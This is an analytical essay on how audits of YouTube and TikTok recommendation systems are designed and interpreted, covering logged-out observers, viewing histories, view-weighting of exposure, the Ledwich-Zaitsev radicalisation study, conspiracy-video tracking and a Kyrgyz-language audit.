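Hosseinmardi and colleagues followed this process for longer, on both the homepage and the list beside the video, in a study mainly of whether recommendations make viewing more partisan. Their puppets replayed 30 videos from the actual history of a heavy viewer of far-right channels, then switched to the history of someone who watched mainstream sources. Within about 30 videos of the switch, the list beside the video looked like a centrist user's and the homepage's average leaning was neutral, but a few far-right recommendations still appeared on the homepage after 90. When the puppets had first watched 120 far-right videos instead of 30, the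 homepage took longer to change, while the list beside the video changed at much the same rate.

The recommendations beside the video presumably changed quickly largely because the current video became more moderate at the moment of the switch. But the far-right suggestions took time to disappear. They should have disappeared immediately if only the current video mattered, so the delay suggests that YouTube also used some of the recent history for this list.

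### Feeds with no current item

In *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, Boeker and Urman (2022) ran pairs of new accounts on the "For You" feed in summer 2021. In most tests, both accounts scrolled through the same number of posts at the same time, but only one liked posts, followed creators or watched some videos for longer. Each test took about 20 runs, two a day.

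The first test measured noise by comparing pairs of identical TikTok accounts that did nothing but scroll. The two feeds differed in 66% of posts when the accounts scrolled through about 150 posts, and in 70% when they scrolled through about 90. TikTok deliberately mixes in varied content, which may explain part of the difference.

With this much noise, even a strong effect of history would look small. If noise changes 66% of posts and a history independently changes 50%, the total difference is $1 - 0.34 \times 0.5$, or 83%. Subtracting the noise leaves an effect of 17 percentage points, although the history changed 50% of posts.

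Boeker and Urman found that every action they tested made the two feeds differ more. Following a creator had the strongest effect, while liking posts and watching some videos for longer had weaker effects of similar size. Location also had an effect. Feeds in the United States had more posts in common with each other than with feeds in Canada, although all the accounts used English. The language setting had less effect than location.

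The result for watching time on TikTok differs from the result on YouTube, where Chandio and colleagues found no significant difference between puppets that watched half of each video and puppets that watched all of it or only a quarter. On TikTok, even pausing at a post can add to the history. A program that scrolls through the feed to collect posts therefore builds up a history, and only the first posts it receives are close to what TikTok would recommend without one.

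On other platforms, a user's history may hardly change the recommendations, at least for some kinds of content. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* reports a similar experiment on YouTube, Reddit and the social network Gab. After the researchers' accounts interacted with far-right material, YouTube promoted extreme content to them, but Reddit and Gab did not.

### Why the answers differ

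Much of the disagreement arises because the studies examined different surfaces. A short history can multiply the share of one kind of content on the homepage, but the current video limits how much the list beside it can change. Haroon and colleagues tested both surfaces with the same puppets. In the test of the list beside a video, each puppet opened a video drawn at random from the training videos and then followed the top suggestion 20 times. For the very-right puppets, the share of very-right videos was 1.7 times its starting level after one step and 1.3 times after 20. For the very-left puppets, the share of very-left videos hardly changed. Haroon and colleagues also cite an earlier audit that found stronger personalisation on the homepage than in this list, and the 2022 data from Liu and colleagues are consistent with this.

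DataSkop is the exception, with half of the suggestions beside a video coming from familiar channels. Its participants had real histories and subscriptions, some built up over years, whereas Chandio and colleagues' puppets had watched 32 videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that watching 120 videos affected the political leaning of this list for no longer than watching 30 did. The length of a history could still affect which channels appear, because a viewer's favourites could keep appearing for years without changing the list's average leaning.

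Chandio and colleagues compared average views, channel variety and the general similarity of texts. Two lists with no videos in common could score the same on the first two measures and fairly close on the third, so their finding on cookies doesn't show that the two groups saw the same videos.

DataSkop's measure has the opposite weakness, because it counts only channels the user already knew. Haroon and colleagues trained some puppets entirely on MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel, and others on the right-leaning Fox News. The top homepage recommendation matched the channel's political side almost every time, but only 23 of 184 recommendations for the MSNBC puppets came from MSNBC, and 21 of 176 for the Fox puppets came from Fox. A count of familiar channels would have missed most of this personalisation.

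Some studies that seem to contradict each other are about different viewers. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that YouTube steers people away from radical content, but, as McCann pointed out in *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, their study covers only new users with no viewing history. Their conclusion could hold for those users but not for the people Haroon and colleagues tried to imitate. Chandio and colleagues mention two other audits, one of which found that YouTube leaned left and the other that it leaned right. Those audits differed in their seeds, how long their puppets watched each video and how they stored the history.

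The studies are also harder to compare because they come from different years. Le Merrer and Trédan published their crawls in 2017. The DataSkop, TikTok and conspiracy-video data come from 2021, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran their puppets in early 2023. Chandio and colleagues give no collection date, but their recommendations included videos about the dispute between Johnny Depp and Amber Heard, which suggests 2022. All of these studies predate the 2025 report on YouTube's language model for finding candidates, which may weigh the watch history and the current video differently than YouTube's earlier system did.

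Recent measurements do little to settle this. The 2026 study by Figeac and colleagues uses data from 2022. The homepage experiment by Chouaki and colleagues is newer, but it measures how the homepage changes after a few visits elsewhere on the web, not after years of watching.

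## The argument from a graph to a platform's behaviour in a given scenario

Lists recorded without a user history can differ greatly from the lists that viewers with histories receive, but they can still be good evidence about a platform. How good depends on what the auditor concludes from them. Auditors seldom write out all the steps between the graph and the conclusion. Written out, the argument has five premises:

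1. The platform really served these lists under the stated conditions.
2. Those conditions occur in real use, or matter for some other reason.
3. The recommendations attached to an item largely persist when a viewer's history is added.
4. The seeds represent the scenario.
5. The measure tracks the harm in question.

If all five conditions hold, the pattern in the graph describes how the platform treats real people in that scenario, meaning with those seeds, on that surface, in that place and language, and at that time.

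### What can go wrong with each premise

Premise 1 can be wrong because auditors can be mistaken about their own conditions. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran automated accounts through proxy servers, some of which were not in the country that the provider had named. TikTok also banned five of the accounts during the study and 15 more afterwards. A platform that can detect a program could also serve it different lists without banning it. Auditors can guard against these problems by checking where their servers are and by collecting some of the lists by hand in an ordinary browser at the same time. Mosnar and colleagues also used EU data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts, but a logged-out observer has no account and probably can't make that check. If doubts remain, the auditor can still report what the platform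 served to the program used in the audit.

A critic of premise 2 can say that too few people arrive with an empty history for YouTube's recommendations to them to matter much. Most viewers probably have some history, but people also open shared links on new phones, in private windows and on library computers, and some switch their history off. Recommendations made without a history can also matter even if few people see them, because they are the platform's default. Faddoul and colleagues hoped to start a discussion about whether conspiracy videos belong in YouTube's baseline recommendations, which people can debate without knowing how many viewers get them.

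Premise 3 is the hardest to defend. Suppose a blank list has 20 videos, two of them extreme, and a viewer's history replaces half of the list. The ten remaining videos may include zero to two extreme ones, and the ten new videos may include zero to ten. The viewer's list could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 60% extreme. An auditor needs to know that the share of extreme videos persists, not just that many of the same videos do.

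The premise has some support. YouTube's fact sheet lists signals about how a video performs, such as whether viewers choose it when YouTube recommends it, separately from signals about the person watching. Chandio and colleagues found that the current video usually affected the list beside it more than earlier viewing did. In the DataSkop data, however, half of the first ten suggestions came from channels the user already knew. The premise doesn't apply to the homepage, where no item is playing.

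An auditor can test premise 3 on a small scale by having a few browsers with histories that fit the scenario visit a sample of the seeds at the same time as several blank browsers. If the share of extreme videos differs no more between the two groups than within them, the blank graph is a reasonable substitute for one collected with those histories. This test takes far less work than building a history for every step of a crawl.

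The objection to premise 4 is that an auditor who starts from suspicious videos will find more of them. Starting there is fine if the scenario concerns someone who has already opened such a video, perhaps from a link in a group chat, but it is a poor basis for conclusions about ordinary viewers. One remedy is to take the seeds from what people search for. For *Empire Amplifier*, the researchers took children's search terms from Google Trends and checked them against the searches of families they had observed. They could confirm 35 of the 59 terms.

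As for premise 5, a label on a video does not establish harm, because the label may be wrong or the viewer may ignore the video. The classifier that Faddoul and colleagues built, for example, sometimes marked videos that debunk conspiracy theories as conspiratorial. The premise is easiest to defend when the harm is close to what the graph records. If parents worry that YouTube offers their children Russian cartoons instead of Kyrgyz ones, the language of the recommended videos is almost exactly their concern. The premise is harder to defend for radicalisation, because a recommendation is only an early step in a long process.

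### Conclusions of different strength

Few conclusions need all five premises in full.

| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| This can happen | An accurate record (premise 1), correct labels for the items found (5) and at least some real viewers in those conditions (2) |
| This changed, or differs between two groups | An accurate record of both sides (1), with errors from missing histories, seeds and labels (3, 4, 5) that are about the same on both sides |
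| This is how often it happens | All five premises, and the number of real people who open each seed |
| This is what it does to users | All five premises, and evidence of what people watch, what they would have watched otherwise and how it affects them |

One well-documented list of recommendations can be enough to show that a platform can make a particular recommendation. If a Holocaust denier's channel appears beside a mainstream news video in a logged-out browser, then YouTube does sometimes recommend that channel there. Showing that a platform does not make a recommendation is much harder, because that conclusion covers every viewer, whatever their history.

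### Ledwich and Zaitsev's null result

In December 2019, Mark Ledwich, a software engineer, and Anna Zaitsev, a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, tested the claim that YouTube's recommendations radicalise people. They selected 816 channels that devoted more than 30% of their content to American politics or culture. Nearly all had more than 10,000 subscribers, and the rest had at least 10,000 views a month. The two researchers and a volunteer watched the channels and tagged them with labels such as "Libertarian", "Conspiracy" and "White Identitarian", keeping each tag that a majority chose. Every day, a program recorded the recommendations beside the channels' videos, using what the researchers called an anonymous account, which had no viewing history.

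They then estimated how many times viewers had been offered each recommendation, which they called "impressions". For a link from video A to video B, the estimate was

$$\text{impressions}_{AB} = \frac{n_{AB}}{n_A} \times \text{views}_A \times 10$$

where $n_{AB}$ is the number of recommendations recorded from A to B, $n_A$ is the number recorded from A to any video, and 10 is the number of recommendations counted per view. If 5% of the recommendations beside a video with a million views led to a particular Fox News video, that made 500,000 impressions. The million views came from real people, most of whom presumably had a history, but the 5% came from an account that had none. The formula therefore assumes that every viewer saw the anonymous list, which is premise 3 in its strongest possible form.

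The recommendations went mostly to large media organisations. Of those from centrist and left-leaning mainstream channels, 51% stayed within that group, 18.2% went to the "Partisan Left" group, which included CNN, and 11% went to the "Partisan Right", which included Fox News. Channels in the "Conspiracy" and "White Identitarian" groups received almost no recommendations. Independent left-wing channels were also disadvantaged. Ledwich and Zaitsev found partial support for the claim that recommendations keep people within similar content. They rejected the claims that YouTube favours the right, exposes people to more extreme content than they would otherwise seek out, or leads mainstream viewers towards the far right. They concluded that the algorithm "actively discourages" viewers from visiting extremist content.

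They acknowledged that a logged-in user might get a different list, but did not expect a drastic difference. They argued that it would be counter-intuitive for YouTube to apply vastly different criteria to anonymous and logged-in users.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had spent a year studying radicalisation on YouTube with students, objected that the study had no real users and no model of how users behave. The study covered suggestions beside videos from a sample of channels and left out the homepage. "Whatever they measured, it's not radicalization," he wrote, according to Tubefilter, a news site about online video. He and the students had concluded that outsiders have no good way to study radicalisation quantitatively.

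McCann thought the observations were valuable but rewrote the abstract to limit its conclusion to "new and anonymous viewers". McCann also pointed out that the paper by YouTube engineers that Ledwich and Zaitsev had cited to support their confidence describes recommendations based on a user's watch history.

The argument about criteria fails because YouTube can use the same formula for everyone and still recommend different videos to different people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a video's score is its relatedness to the current video plus its match with the viewer's history. A mainstream video scores 5 for relatedness and an extreme one scores 2. The anonymous account has no history, so the mainstream video always ranks higher, 5 to 2. For someone who has watched a lot of similar extreme material, the history match adds 4 to the extreme video's score, so it ranks higher, 6 to 5.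 Repeating the request from the anonymous account would not reveal this difference, however many times it was done.

A null result from an observer with no history therefore can't rule out that a platform promotes extreme content to people who have one. Ledwich had attacked Kevin Roose's *New York Times* article about a radicalised YouTube user. Roose replied that radicalisation has to be studied with personalised data collected over time, because that is how people experience it. The study's anonymous account had no history, so it could not test whether personalisation was the cause. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* names the lack of personalisation as a limitation of the study, and in its own experiment with personalised accounts, YouTube did promote extreme content.

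Links between videos can lead a logged-out user towards the extremes, as they did in a small share of the walks simulated by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. Some critics therefore went too far in the other direction. Tubefilter wrote that the algorithm is incapable of leading a logged-out user to increasingly radical content, and that the study's fatal flaw was not logging in. But a logged-out browser can build up a history, and a new account starts without one.

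In a post replying to Narayanan, which Quartz summarised, Ledwich and Zaitsev said that "real-world feedback" confirmed their findings, because conspiracy theorists were complaining that the algorithm sent traffic to Fox News. These complaints are relevant to premise 3 because channel owners see traffic from viewers of every kind, but they don't show how large the shift was or whether it extended to the channels' most devoted viewers. Ledwich and Zaitsev also defended simply counting recommendations as useful for later, more qualitative research.

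In CJR's *The YouTube ‘radicalization engine’ debate continues* (2020), Ledwich added that much of the research cited for radicalisation also relied on anonymous data. That was a fair point about any study that used such data to estimate how often real users are led to extreme content. But the two sides are still not equal, because an observer with no history who reaches an Alt-right channel shows that such a visitor can reach one, whereas failing to reach one doesn't show that nobody else can.

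Zaitsev described the result more cautiously than the abstract did. According to Tubefilter, Zaitsev told the outlet FFWD that they did not really claim that YouTube deradicalises people, only that it was a leap to say it radicalises them. The abstract goes further than their data, which support the narrower but still useful claim that in late 2019 YouTube's suggestions for visitors without a history favoured mainstream channels over independent ones.

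The journal *First Monday* published Ledwich and Zaitsev's study in 2020, and researchers still cite it without this restriction. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation* (2026), for example, presents it as a finding about YouTube's algorithm in general. Ledwich and Zaitsev may have been right to doubt that recommendations were the main route to extremism. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist* (2022), which followed real users in 2020, found that people mostly reached extremist channels by seeking them out. In an undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ledwich called a study of real people's browsing the best evidence available, but said even this did not fully settle how much influence recommendations have.

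### Fifteen months with the same observer

Faddoul and colleagues asked whether YouTube was keeping its promise of 25 January 2019 to recommend fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. YouTube said in June that viewing time from recommendations of such videos had fallen by more than 50%, and in December it raised the figure to 70%.

To check this, they started with the 250 most-subscribed English-language channels and followed recommendations until they had 12,000 channels. They kept a cluster of 1,103 news and information channels and added 43 by hand. Every day, they took the latest video from each channel, recorded the first 20 suggestions beside it, and analysed the 1,000 videos suggested most often. They collected more than 8 million recommendations over 15 months. A classifier used each video's transcript, title, description, tags and comments to estimate how likely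 it was to be conspiratorial. On test videos, it caught 86% of the conspiratorial ones, and 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial.

The conspiratorial share fell from a peak of almost 10% around the end of 2018 to a low of 3% in early June 2019, then rose part of the way back. But when weighted by the views of each starting video, the share had risen steadily since May 2019, and by the end of the study it was only 40% below its level when YouTube first announced the changes.

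The change is easier to defend than the level. Suppose that at time $t$ the true share of conspiracy videos among the recommendations real viewers receive is $x_t$, and that the audit measures

$$m_t = k \, x_t$$

The factor $k$ combines everything that makes the audit too high or too low, such as missing histories, unrepresentative seeds and videos the classifier overlooks. To get the level from $m_t$, an auditor has to know $k$. To get the relative change, it is enough that $k$ stays the same, because

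$$\frac{m_2}{m_1} = \frac{k \, x_2}{k \, x_1} = \frac{x_2}{x_1}$$

Keeping the observer, the seeds and the classifier fixed can let an audit measure relative change correctly even when it undercounts. For example, an audit that always finds only half of the conspiracy videos will still measure a 40% fall correctly.

But $k$ can change. In the following invented example, 90% of viewers see the same share of conspiracy videos as the blank observer, and the other 10% have a history of watching such videos.

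| | Blank observer and 90% of viewers | Viewers with a conspiracy history | Average of all viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 40% | 13% |
| After | 5% | 40% | 8.5% |

The blank observer measures a fall of 50%, but the average falls by only about 35%, and nothing improves for the viewers who see the most conspiracy videos. If their share had risen to 85%, the average would not have fallen. Faddoul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether personalised recommendations changed at the same pace.

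According to Faddoul and colleagues, YouTube reduced conspiratorial recommendations mainly by acting on whole channels. The ten channels with the most conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 had accounted for more than 20% of such recommendations, but later accounted for less than 0.5%. Some decline was to be expected, because any group picked for being at the top tends to fall back, but ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain a drop this large. Removing a channel from the default recommendations may have had much less effect on people who already subscribed to it or watched it often.

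The classifier could also have become less accurate over time. More than half of its score came from the wording of comments, and much of the rest from the wording of the video. Faddoul and colleagues suggest that some creators may have learned to evade YouTube's moderation. If they did so by toning down their titles and descriptions, the classifier may also have missed more of their videos, in which case part of the measured fall would not be real.

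YouTube's 70% drop and the audit's 40% drop could both be correct, because YouTube measures the time people spend watching such videos after recommendations from channels they don't subscribe to, whereas the audit counted recommendations. If recommendations fell by 40% and each one led to half as much viewing as before, viewing time would fall to $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ of its old level, a 70% drop. YouTube's figure also leaves out subscribed channels, so neither number covers the viewers whose recommendations were perhaps the least likely to improve.

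The headline figures from this audit and Ledwich and Zaitsev's cannot be interpreted without knowing that Faddoul and colleagues judged individual videos, whereas Ledwich and Zaitsev judged channels. A Fox News video about a conspiracy theory could therefore count as conspiratorial in the first study and as a recommendation towards the mainstream in the second. The difference matters because, after YouTube's change of policy, five channels, including Fox News, went from supplying less than 0.5% of conspiratorial recommendations to supplying 25%. The classifier made mistakes, though, so some of these videos may only have reported on a theory.

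### Starting from a possible harm

Both of these audits started with a large set of channels. Meßmer and Degeling recommend starting with a possible harm and then choosing the measurement. They designed their method for audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess "systemic risks" but left it unclear how to test anything so broad.

Their audit has four steps. The auditors first study the platform and bring in the people they need, including representatives of those who might be harmed. They then write and rank "risk scenarios", develop measurements for the most important ones, and evaluate the results in a report that others can reproduce. A risk scenario is a hypothesis about harm with five parts. Meßmer and Degeling give an example based on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of TikTok:

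- affected party: an individual user
- characteristics: in their early twenties and going through a personal crisis
- harm: excessive exposure to videos that describe or show self-harm
- platform involvement: the recommender system behind the "For You" feed
- wider effect: a worsening mental health crisis among young adults

Under the act, platforms must consider how severe and probable each risk is. Some auditors multiply the two, but Meßmer and Degeling think putting a number on damage to someone's self-esteem would be subjective and close to cynical. They instead rank scenarios as "high" or "normal" priority according to how many people are affected, whether the harm can be reversed or remedied, and whether the platform already does something about it. They have no "low" category because the scenarios concern fundamental rights. With only two categories, auditors may still have to choose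 among many high-priority scenarios with little guidance.

Specifying the affected party and their characteristics also shows whether a blank observer is suitable. TikTok would detect a personal crisis mainly from what the person watches and how long they watch it, so a new account with no distinctive viewing pattern is unsuitable for the scenario above. If the scenario were instead a teenager opening a diet video from a shared link on a device with no history, the recommendations a blank observer gets beside that video would be close to what the teenager sees.

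### The Kyrgyzstan audit

*Empire Amplifier* followed roughly this order. Before the audit, researchers spent about eight months with 15 ethnic Kyrgyz families in Bishkek, who had 46 children. Of the 74 YouTube videos they saw the children watch, 70 were in Russian. Parents and grandparents feared that YouTube was drawing the children away from the Kyrgyz language and, with it, Kyrgyz traditions. In Meßmer and Degeling's terms, the affected party was a child from a Kyrgyz family, the harm was being steered towards Russian-language videos, and the wider effect was the loss of a language.

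The researchers then tested the three ways they had seen children find videos: on the homepage, by searching and by following suggestions. Students in Bishkek labelled the languages in 10,741 videos by hand.

On the homepages of blank browsers, Russian and Kyrgyz videos were about equally common in Bishkek and nearly so in the village of Kochkor. Hardly anyone around Kochkor is a native Russian speaker, so a nearly even mix does not reflect what people speak there. An auditor who looked only at the mix of videos might have missed this and called the platform balanced.

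Searches in Russian mostly returned Russian videos, and searches in Kyrgyz mostly returned Kyrgyz ones. But for words spelled the same in both languages, such as "Minecraft" and "Harry Potter", the odds that a result was in Russian were about 4.8 times the odds that it was in Kyrgyz. Many of these words are names from international pop culture, which often appeal to children.

For the third test, browsers with a history of ten videos took eight random steps through YouTube, each time either choosing a recommendation or returning to the homepage. Browsers with a history of Russian children's videos received mostly Russian recommendations throughout, and those with a history of Kyrgyz videos for adults received mostly Kyrgyz ones. But browsers with a history of Kyrgyz children's videos started with more Kyrgyz recommendations than any other kind and ended with more English and wordless ones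 than Kyrgyz ones.

The paper concludes that a child who shows a clear preference for Kyrgyz is likely to see fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than a new user. If so, a history can push recommendations away from what the viewer has been watching, and an audit without histories would not show this. However, the new users' figure comes from the homepage alone, while the children's comes from a walk across several surfaces, so some of the difference may be due to the surfaces or to where the random steps led. The contrast between the Kyrgyz and Russian children's histories is more reliable because both groups followed the same procedure.

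The audit also found that a browser that played Kyrgyz videos for adults and then children's videos, as if a parent had handed over a phone, received more Kyrgyz recommendations than one that played only the children's videos. This held even when the children's videos were in Russian. Parents could use this effect to get more Kyrgyz recommendations for their children.

These results support conclusions about what can happen and how recommendations differ between histories. They don't show how often real children in Bishkek receive Russian suggestions, because children don't choose at random. They also can't show how much YouTube has contributed to the decline of Kyrgyz. The researchers heard children quoting Russian videos, which fits the parents' fears, but some of the parents also spoke mostly Russian to their children.

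The scenario did not transfer well to other countries. When the researchers repeated the audit in Algeria, they expected YouTube to favour French, the language of the former colonial power, but it most often recommended recitations from the Quran. Without knowing what Algerian families were worried about, the researchers could not interpret this result.

### How long findings last

Even a sound conclusion may stop being true. In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues repeated tests from earlier TikTok audits, including the one Boeker and Urman had run more than three and a half years before. They again ran accounts in pairs, with one account in each pair as a control, for up to four sessions of 250 videos each.

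Repeating the tests took five months and about nine person-months of work. The published code for one earlier audit lacked essential parts, and the code for another was no longer available. Boeker and Urman had set some accounts to look for videos about a sports event that was now long over. TikTok had also changed, and about one item in four was now an advertisement.

The main finding also differed. Boeker and Urman had found that following a creator changed the feed most, but in 2025 watching a video for longer had the strongest effect. Following may have seemed weak in 2025 because TikTok did not register most of the follows, rather than because it had changed its algorithm. When Mosnar and colleagues obtained TikTok's records of their accounts, most of the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website, while actions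 in the mobile app appeared as expected.

The result also depended on the measure. A shift from popular videos to obscure ones is often taken as a sign of personalisation. By that measure, liking and following at random had a strong effect, with the average popularity of the videos falling by 67%, compared with 18% for the control accounts. Watching random videos for longer seemed to have no effect, since popularity fell by 2%, compared with 38% for the controls. When Mosnar and colleagues compared hashtags instead, watching for longer had the strongest effect, though it made the feeds less similar by only about one or two percentage points.

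The 2025 study also reports that the feeds of identical accounts had become much less alike, with a similarity of 10% compared with 35% in Boeker and Urman's earlier audit. This comparison is shaky because the 10% measures shared hashtags and the 35% measures shared posts. In another part of the 2025 study, the similarity between identically configured American accounts was between 25% and 38%.

When a repeated audit produces a different result, the platform may have changed, but so may the videos, the way the accounts connect or the counting method. Mosnar and colleagues point out that nobody can separate changes in content from changes in the algorithm if the earlier auditors did not publish the videos they were recommended. They repeated some of their own tests within a short period and found no significant differences, which suggests that chance was not the main problem.

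How long a conclusion holds depends on how strong it is. The finding that YouTube recommended certain channels to logged-out visitors in 2019 will stay true, but a percentage measured in 2019 cannot be assumed to hold today. Publication dates can also mislead. *Empire Amplifier* appeared in 2026, but its search terms date from May 2023.

It is hard to resume measuring a trend after a gap. Faddoul and colleagues published their seed channels, their training videos and a list of the recommended videos that their classifier had flagged. Anyone continuing their measurements now would need a classifier that recognises newer conspiracy theories, and would have to run it on the old recommendations too, so that the figures were comparable. The published list would not be enough for that, because it leaves out the videos the original classifier did not flag, including any conspiracy videos it missed.

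## From recommended videos to what people see and watch

A recommendation can affect somebody only if several things happen in turn. The platform has to list video B beside video A under at least some conditions. A real person has to open video A and get that list. The person then has to click on video B, or let autoplay start it, and watch it rather than close it after a few seconds. Finally, the video has to have an effect, for instance on what the person believes.

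A recommendation graph covers only the first step between recommending a video and someone watching it. Auditors who send simulated walkers through a graph rely on assumptions about the later steps. Other researchers have followed real people through those steps, using browsing records, volunteers' own accounts and experiments. Most of their evidence concerns American YouTube users.

### Weighting by views

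To find out how many harmful suggestions people receive, an auditor has to count each video's list as often as people open that video. Let $V_i$ be the number of views of video $i$, and let $h_i$ be the harmful share of the suggestions beside it. If every view comes with equally many suggestions, total exposure is proportional to $\sum_i V_i h_i$. Dividing by the total number of views gives the harmful share of all the suggestions people are shown:

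$$E = \frac{\sum_i V_i h_i}{\sum_i V_i}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 970 of 1,000 views are of ordinary videos, where 0.2% of suggestions are harmful. The other 30 are of fringe videos, where the figure is 40%. Then

$$E = \frac{970 \times 0.2\% + 30 \times 40\%}{1000} \approx 1.4\%$$

An auditor who collected the same number of lists from each kind of video and took a plain average would get 20.1%, more than fourteen times as much. That average would be correct for the collected lists, but people open one kind of video far more often than the other.

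The result depends heavily on the number of fringe views, which the graph doesn't contain. With 10 fringe views instead of 30, exposure would be about 0.6%, and with 60 it would be about 2.6%. Public view counts supply some of the missing information, and Faddoul and colleagues used them to weight their estimates. But a view count includes every view since the video was uploaded, so an old video can have a high count but few current viewers. The value of $h_i$ is also uncertain if it comes from a browser without a history, because the people who open fringe videos may get different lists.

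The average can be low even when the distribution is very uneven. In the example, the 30 fringe views account for about 86% of harmful suggestions. If two enthusiasts are responsible for all 30 views, they receive most of the harmful suggestions, while one in 500 of the suggestions shown to everyone else is harmful.

At the first level of Jung and colleagues' opioid graph, 5.4% of recommendations from videos opposing the myths led to myth-supporting ones, less than half the rate for myth-supporting videos. The number of myth-supporting videos recommended to real viewers therefore also depends on which of these videos they open, and how often.

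### What viewers were shown and what they clicked

For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded which videos YouTube suggested to real people and which suggestions they followed. They recruited 1,181 Americans from a survey panel, oversampled heavy YouTube users and people who had expressed strong racial or gender resentment, and weighted the results to resemble the US adult population. Between July and December 2020, a browser extension logged the participants' browsing and saved a copy of each YouTube video page they opened. The saved pages showed the suggestions beside each video, usually 20, and the "Subscribe" button showed whether the viewer already subscribed to the channel.

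The researchers used experts' lists to label channels as "alternative" or "extremist". The 322 alternative channels, of which Joe Rogan's was the most prominent, try to legitimise discredited views by presenting them as marginalised. The 290 extremist channels include David Duke's. The table shows how often recommendations led to either kind.

| Channel being watched | Share of all views | Suggestions shown that led to alternative or extremist channels | Suggestions followed that led there |
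|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | 3.0% | 50.3% | 53.7% |
| Extremist | 0.5% | 54.3% | 73.8% |
| Mainstream news and all others | about 97% | very few | almost none |

These figures are fairly close to those in the invented example. The first two rows contribute $3.0\% \times 0.503 + 0.5\% \times 0.543$, or about 1.8% of all suggestions shown, and the third row adds a little more. An unweighted average of the three rows would be about 35%.

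The last column shows that people don't pick suggestions at random, as some simulated walkers do. People watching extremist channels followed suggestions to alternative or extremist videos more often than random selection would predict. People watching channels that were neither alternative nor extremist almost never followed them. Random walks therefore underestimate the first group's persistence and bear little resemblance to the second group's behavior.

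Subscribers received far more of these recommendations per person than non-subscribers. The about 6% of participants who subscribed to at least one alternative channel received 53.1% of all recommendations to such channels and made 67.2% of the clicks on them. The about 3% who subscribed to extremist channels received 44.7% of the recommendations to those channels and made 49.0% of the clicks. Chen and colleagues conclude that non-subscribers rarely see or follow these recommendations. That is true of the average non-subscriber, but non-subscribers as a group made about half of the clicks on recommendations to extremist channels.

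The researchers also counted how often people took a step that fits the idea of a rabbit hole. They applied four conditions, one after another:

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
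| The person did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1.0% of participants reached an extremist channel in a way that met all four conditions. The two columns can leave quite different impressions, because one visit in 10,000 sounds negligible, while 3.0% of participants is about one person in 33 over a median of 133 days.

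The definition is strict about subscriptions, since an earlier recommendation may have led somebody to subscribe. It is more generous about clicks, counting even a single one by a person who never watched such a video again. Chen and colleagues also could not check whether people looked at the suggestions on their screens, so people may not have seen every suggestion recorded as shown.

### How people arrived

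*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used a much larger panel that covers earlier years. The market research company Nielsen had recorded the desktop browsing of 309,813 American YouTube users between January 2016 and December 2019. The records don't include the videos that YouTube recommended, so the researchers looked at the page each person had visited just before a video.

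Before watching a far-right video, people had most often been on an outside website (41.3%) or another YouTube video (35.8%). Most of the rest had been on the homepage (7.9%), a channel page (6.9%) or a search (6.4%). Videos from mainstream left-leaning channels followed another video slightly more often (40.1%). Far-right viewers were also about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites, which suggests that they already had these tastes when they came to YouTube.

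Recommendations could account for up to 44% of the recorded arrivals at far-right videos, counting arrivals from previous videos and from the homepage, which is itself a list of recommendations. The true limit may be higher, because a person who opens a suggested video in a background tab can appear to have come from an outside site. But someone who watches two videos in a row may have found the second without a recommendation.

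Outside links were also common for ordinary videos. In the 2020 data from Chen and colleagues, 46.6% of visits to extremist videos came from outside YouTube, modestly more than the 41.1% for videos that were not news, alternative or extremist. The kind of site stood out more, as 9.3% of views of extremist videos followed a visit to an alternative social network, such as Gab or 4chan.

The Nielsen records can also be used to test whether people drift towards extreme videos as they keep watching. If recommendations caused this drift, far-right videos should become more common later in a session. In sessions of at least 20 videos, they were if anything slightly more common near the start. Four in five sessions contained only one video, so a simulated walk of 20 steps represents something few people do in one sitting.

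This test could miss a slower drift, such as a homepage changing over several months. Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore also tracked which kind of political channel people mainly watched from month to month. One kind was "anti-woke" channels, which oppose progressive movements but usually don't endorse far-right ideas. About 2% of this audience moved to the far-right audience the next month, while about 6% of the far-right audience moved the other way. But the anti-woke audience grew much larger than the far-right one, so the numbers of people moving in each direction may have been closer than the percentages suggest.

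### Taking the choice away

Browsing records mix what YouTube offers with what people choose. To separate the two, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues recruited 1,639 American users in autumn 2020 and had them click through recommendations in their own accounts (*Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, 2026). Each participant started from one of 24 videos, assigned at random. Some clicked whichever suggestion interested them most, while others had to follow a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second one. A browser plug-in recorded what YouTube suggested at each step.

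Republicans received somewhat more conservative suggestions than everyone else when participants chose freely, but this difference disappeared when participants followed a fixed rule. In both conditions, the political leaning of the current video strongly predicted the leaning of the next suggestions, and the influence of earlier videos faded quickly. Brown and colleagues found that the range of suggestions narrowed and that both Democrats and Republicans moved towards moderately conservative videos. They found no general movement towards the extremes.

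These results give some support to the premise that an item's recommendations persist when a viewer's history is added. The participants had real accounts, yet the average leaning of their suggestions under a fixed rule depended on the videos they had just watched and not on their party. The evidence is limited to average leaning and to one session per participant.

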